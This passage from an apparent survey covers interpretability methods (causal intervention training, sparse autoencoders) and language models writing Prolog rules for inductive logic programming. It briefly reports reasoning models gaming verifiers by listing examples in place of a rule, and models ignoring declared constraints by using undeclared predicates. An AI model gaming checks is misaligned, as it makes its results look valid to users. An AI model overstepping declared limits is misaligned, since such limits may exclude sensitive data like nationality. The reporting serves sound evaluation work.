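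The training in the second row is the closest to a concept layer. It trains the units to contain the right information but doesn't train the rest of the network to use it correctly. The last row shows how much the method depended on another piece of human knowledge, that a digit means the same thing in every position. The researchers also needed to know which digit each image showed, because the causal model can't calculate the answer without those labels. With text, a program can sometimes work out the intermediate values from the input.

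The largest network in the paper is BERT, a 12-layer language model, whose task was to classify how the meanings of two sentences are related. Training on extra examples gave almost perfect task accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy. Interchange intervention training brought both close to 100%. The software library *pyvene* (2024) includes code for applying the method to the language model GPT-2.

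If the loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model correctly predicts the effect of every such replacement on the network. Researchers rarely reach zero, and since n inputs form n² pairs, they usually test a random sample of pairs. Even a loss of zero doesn't show that the causal model is true of the world, so a mistaken model can give the network a mistaken structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for people with type 1 diabetes, notes that assigning variables to units differently can change the results.

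### Looking for concepts after training

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) leave the original network as it is. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because a network represents more features than it has neurons. An SAE is a second, smaller network that translates a layer's activations h into a much longer list z, in which most numbers are zero, and then tries to reconstruct h from z. If ĥ is the reconstruction, its loss is

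‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active features. For some data, the second term can resolve the problem of rotated axes. Suppose every input has exactly one of two features, so that z is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), which raises the penalty from 1 to 1.41. Training the SAE therefore favours the original axes. But the penalty only favours features that are rarely active, and people may have no word for them.

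Researchers usually name a feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by reading the texts that activate it most. They supply no concepts beforehand, and nothing guarantees that a feature will match one. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) tested SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model and found that SAEs with more features separate concepts better. However, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that a language model's own neurons can describe its computations as sparsely as SAE features do.

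Researchers have used a related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, to trace circuits in commercial language models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested such transcoders on a small logical network with a known circuit. The transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which gave the same answers but hid the intermediate steps. Matching the network's behaviour was therefore not enough to make the description faithful.

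Some recent SAEs use labels to reserve features for chosen concepts. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested one on GPT-2 with questions about six properties of 1,000 invented people, such as their birth date and university. They first trained the SAE without labels, then reserved one feature, or slot, for each property and left 10,000 features free. The second stage of training adds three terms to the loss. The first term trains the right slot to respond to each question, the second keeps the slots from correlating with the free features, and the third trains the slots to predict the answer.

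The researchers tested the slots by strengthening one that didn't match the question. When they asked GPT-2 for a person's birth date but strengthened the "university" slot, it answered "Wesleyan University". They counted a swap as successful only if the model named the correct university for that person.

| Training | Right slot for new phrasings | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
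| Without matching slots to properties | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Without separating slots from free features | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Without predicting the answer | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Guessing would find the right slot 16.7% of the time. The paper's summary gives a higher success rate for swaps (94.8%) than its detailed results do. The third row resembles leakage in a concept bottleneck. The slots usually identify the property, but changing them barely affects the answer, probably because the free features carry the same information. In the fourth row, the slots don't reliably identify the property. Swapping them can change the answer, but this took a swap 50 times as strong as with all three terms. Anyone relying on a slot's name therefore has to test both whether the slot identifies the property and whether changing it changes the answer.

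Other versions combine labels and free features differently. *Concept-SAE* (2025) also uses labels that mark where a concept appears in an image. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a system that deletes the least useful features of an existing SAE and adds concepts that the user specifies. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) fixes in advance which concepts are active in each example.

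Yang and colleagues ran their main tests only on GPT-2, with questions written from templates. They caution that the one-to-one match between slots and properties comes from the labels and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises information. A successful swap shows that strengthening a slot can change the model's answer, but the model may normally reach its answers in another way.

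## Rules and background knowledge written by language models

Developers can also leave a network's internals alone and require it to output an explicit rule. If a language model writes a Prolog program that defines grandparents, and Prolog runs it, people can read the program to see how the system classifies a pair of relatives, without knowing how the model came up with the program. Language models can also write the background knowledge and declarations for an ILP system, a job that used to take an expert.

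### Proposing rules and testing them

Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, describe a variant of Popper in which a language model proposes the programs:

1. The model receives the background knowledge, the examples and the mode declarations, and writes three candidate programs.
2. Prolog runs each candidate on every example, and ALBI picks the one with the best score.
3. If that candidate covers some positive examples and no negative ones, ALBI keeps its rules and asks for more rules to cover the rest.
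4. If it covers negative examples or doesn't run, the model gets a description of the failure with some of the misclassified examples, and tries again.
5. Once a program classifies every example correctly, the model tries three times to shorten it, and Prolog checks each shorter version.

A candidate that covers no negative examples scores 100 plus the percentage of positive examples it covers. Any other candidate scores F₁ / (1 + the number of negative examples it covers), which is below 1. In the grandparent family, the rule about a mother's mother covers one of the four positive examples and scores 125. The rule that only requires A to be somebody's mother covers two positive examples but also the negative example, so it scores 0.29.

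When a program fails, Popper permanently excludes every related program that must fail too. ALBI only describes the failure to the language model in words, so the model may repeat a mistake that Prolog has already reported. If ALBI finds no program within 20 rounds, one may still exist.

Benterki and colleagues tested three models on 30 tasks from Popper's own collection. They also repeated each task with code names such as `p1` in place of the predicate names:

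| System | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Average rounds with code names | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | 30 | 6.8 | not tested | 82 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 334 s |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 398 s |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1,632 s |

The models therefore use the meaning of names, which does not affect Popper, but they could solve these tasks without it. An older model, OpenAI's o3, relied more on names. In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026), it had to define odd numbers. It found the expected rules when given the predicates' names, but returned only a list of facts when given code names.

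Benterki and colleagues take their result as evidence that the models reason about structure. However, the tasks are public, and a model may recognise a familiar problem even when its names are removed. One model recognised poker after Yu and colleagues replaced the suits and ranks with neutral labels.

### Declarations become requests

Aleph and Popper cannot write a rule that their declarations forbid. ALBI puts the declarations into the prompt, and the models did not always keep to them. One task came from Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about arrangements of coloured pieces. A model solved it in four rounds with the sign `\=` ("is different from"), which the declarations did not include. Popper, which could not use the sign, needed 26 rounds. GPT 5.4 Pro also rewrote rules about lists. Here `f` is true of a list that contains only even numbers:

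```
f(A) :- head(A,B), even(B), tail(A,C), f(C).
f([A|B]) :- even(A), f(B).
```

The lower version uses Prolog's built-in notation for a list with first element A and remainder B. It is shorter and probably easier for a Prolog programmer to read.

Other departures could matter more. Suppose a bank's background knowledge records customers' nationality for tax purposes, but the declarations exclude `nationality` from the rules for granting loans. Aleph can't use it, but a language model that sees all the background knowledge might, and Prolog would run the rule without reporting an error. The bank could prevent this with a small program that rejects any rule containing an undeclared predicate.

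Language models also use knowledge that nobody has declared. One of the 30 tasks was to work out which memory locations the pointers in a computer program can refer to, and it had no negative examples. Gemini wrote the four textbook rules on its first attempt. Popper's solution relied on coincidences in the background facts and would fail on larger programs. GPT 5.4 Pro damaged a correct rule while trying to shorten it, and the result still passed the Prolog test because no negative example contradicted it. Gemini's textbook knowledge was a good bias here, but users can't read it in advance or object to it, as they can with a metarule or a mode declaration.

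### How complex a rule models can find

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) generates tasks automatically to control their difficulty. Each task describes several trains, and a language model has to write a rule that separates the eastbound ones from the westbound ones. An easy rule is that the train has a long car. Later levels have more trains, more predicates and longer rules, some of which involve arithmetic or recursion. The model's rule is run in Prolog and counts as correct if it classifies every train in the task correctly.

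| Model | Valid Prolog | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% |
| o3 | 80% | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 99% | 82% | 41% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 70% | 7% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o always wrote valid Prolog but solved almost nothing beyond the easy tasks, so its difficulty was in finding the rule, not in writing Prolog. Helff and colleagues found rules that were too broad or too narrow, failures to generalize from the particular trains, and reasoning that went in circles. The two best models reason at length before answering, so running the 1,000 test tasks cost $103 for GPT-5 and $207 for o3. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do better.

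Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some reasoning models pass checks of this kind by listing the examples instead of stating a rule, so checking only the given examples is not enough.

### Fitting the examples without finding the rule

A formula that names no individuals can also fit the examples by accident. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) gave 14 language models small artificial worlds whose objects had two properties and two relations. Some objects in each world belonged to an unknown concept, and the model had to write one formula that picked them out in every world. He then took the formulas that fit and tested them on new worlds.

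GPT-5.4's formula was right on 92.6% of the new worlds when it was about as short as the one Batzoglou had used to label the objects, but on only 24.8% when it was longer. Difficult tasks might lead to both long formulas and mistakes, so he also compared different models' answers to the same task. In that comparison, compact formulas were right on 86.9% of the new worlds and very long ones on 12.5%.

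A common mistake was to replace "every" with "some". For example, the concept might be "every friend of X has a colleague who plays chess", but the model writes "some friend of X plays chess", which may also be true of many of the same people.

In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), Batzoglou adds a loop. The model sees which objects its best formula misclassifies and can try again, up to six attempts in all. Between attempts, a program tries to repair the formula. If the formula leaves out objects that belong, the program looks for a condition that covers them and attaches it with "or". If the formula includes objects that don't belong, it attaches a condition with "and" to exclude them. Batzoglou compared this with giving the model the original prompt up to six times and keeping the best answer. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 64 difficult ones:

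| Model | Fits the examples: repeated prompt | Fits the examples: with the loop | Right on all new worlds: repeated prompt | Right on all new worlds: with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 57 | 19 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36 | 52 | 18 | 21 |
| Grok 4.5 | 24 | 33 | 16 | 12 |

The loop helped every model fit the examples, but most of the additional formulas that fit failed on new worlds, and Grok 4.5 had fewer correct formulas than before. Of the 57 formulas from GPT-5.6 Sol that fit the examples, 31 were more than 25 symbols longer than the original. Hardly any formulas that long were correct on all the new worlds, while all those no longer than the original were correct. Anyone can patch a wrong formula until it fits a fixed set of examples, but a reader would have trouble finding the concept among the patches.

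On a larger set of 300 tasks, a conventional solver with templates designed for this benchmark fitted the examples in 179 tasks and was right on all the new worlds in 163. DeepSeek V4 Pro with the loop fitted the examples in more tasks, 202, but was right on all the new worlds in fewer, 107. At least part of the solver's advantage came from having templates designed by someone who knew what kind of formula to expect, as with Metagol's metarules.

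### Models that write the vocabulary

Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, leave the search for rules to an ILP system and use language models to prepare its input:

1. One model reads a few sample texts and writes the predicates, their types and the size limits for rules.
2. Another model criticises the list for missing, redundant or irrelevant concepts, while a program checks the format. The first model revises the list until it passes, for at most five rounds.
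3. A third model translates all the texts into facts.
4. An ILP system called MaxSynth finds the program with the lowest total of size, false positives and false negatives.

For example, the models turn "a black formal shoe made of leather" into `black(shoe_001)`, `formal_shoes(shoe_001)` and `leather(shoe_001)`. One task was to learn which shoes are suitable for business, and the other was a version of Zendo. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels and compared their system with two methods in which a language model writes the hypothesis itself:

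| Method | What applies the rule to a new case | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues' system | Logic program | 88% | 77–81% |
| Iterative Hypothesis Refinement | Python code | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| HypoGeniC | Language model | 52–83% | 47–73% |

The ranges cover different language models. On shoes, Iterative Hypothesis Refinement did better than Yang and colleagues' method with three of the four models and failed completely with the fourth, although Yang and colleagues claim that their method consistently outperforms the others. Iterative Hypothesis Refinement also received structured data instead of text. The advantage of Yang and colleagues' method is on Zendo, where rules have to relate several pieces to one another.

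The researchers generated the shoe labels from known rules, so we can compare these with a learned program they give as an illustration:

| Rule behind the labels | Learned rule |
|---|---|
| Black, leather, formal and expensive | Formal and expensive |
| Synthetic leather, casual and very comfortable | Synthetic leather and very comfortable |

The learned rules are short, use ordinary words and sound sensible, but the first would classify expensive formal shoes in red canvas as suitable. If all colours, materials, styles and prices are equally common, only about three of the 40 or so unsuitable shoes in the training data would be formal and expensive. Adding "black" and "leather" would therefore correct about three errors and add two conditions to the program. MaxSynth gives errors and conditions equal weight, so it could leave both conditions out if the sample happened to contain slightly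 fewer of these shoes.

The vocabulary was also easy to find, because the researchers generated the descriptions from templates that name every relevant property. Yu and colleagues object that predicates obtained this way cover only what the texts state explicitly.

### Whether the rule makes the decision

The three methods in that comparison also differ in whether their rules are faithful. HypoGeniC writes its rule in English, then gives the rule and each new case to the language model, which classifies the case. On one Zendo task, the rule was that an arrangement must contain at least two green pieces. The model may follow this rule, miscount, or respond to something else in the description, so the rule describes the decision but may not determine it. Someone could test whether the model follows the rule by writing a program that counts green pieces and comparing its answers with the model's.

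Iterative Hypothesis Refinement runs its rule as code, so the code determines the result. In Yang and colleagues' system, a learned program also determines the result, but from facts that a language model extracts from the text. If a pair of shoes is described as one that "would suit a wedding", the model might wrongly record or omit `formal_shoes`, and the rule can't correct the error. A user who needs a completely faithful rule would have to enter the facts from a form or a measuring instrument.

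When a language model writes a program, readers can't see the reasoning that produced it, even if the program makes every decision. This doesn't change what the program does, but readers know less about the alternatives. When Popper returns a program, its user knows that no smaller permitted program fits the examples. A language model's program has no such guarantee, so being the model's best attempt is weak evidence that it is the right program.

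### Checking the definitions

If a model writes the primitives as well, a reader has to inspect those definitions too. Suppose a model defines `ancestor` like this:

```
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,B).
ancestor(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).
```

This stops at grandparents, but it passes every test on a family with three generations. Such mistakes are a realistic concern. *DatalogBench* (2026) tests six models on writing Datalog programs from English descriptions. With one type of prompt, their programs gave exactly the right results on 68% to 85% of tasks without recursion, but only 24% to 51% of tasks with it. The models generally recognised that a task needed recursion but still got the program wrong.

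Facts are harder to inspect than definitions because there are so many more of them. A person can check a random sample against the original texts. If 5% of the facts are wrong, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the chance is 39%.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists translation between natural and formal languages among the things that language models can do. This might make readable vocabularies easier to produce. A chemist could have a model turn a textbook chapter into definitions of rings and groups, instead of spending weeks encoding them. But the paper describes getting a machine to change its own representational language and invent concepts that its designers did not specify as an unresolved challenge. It also warns that AI scientists could "automate error" and calls for complete provenance, a record of where each result came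 from. For background knowledge, such a record could give the source text of every definition, the model that wrote it and the person who checked it. A chemist who doubted a rule about aromatic rings could then compare the definition with the textbook.
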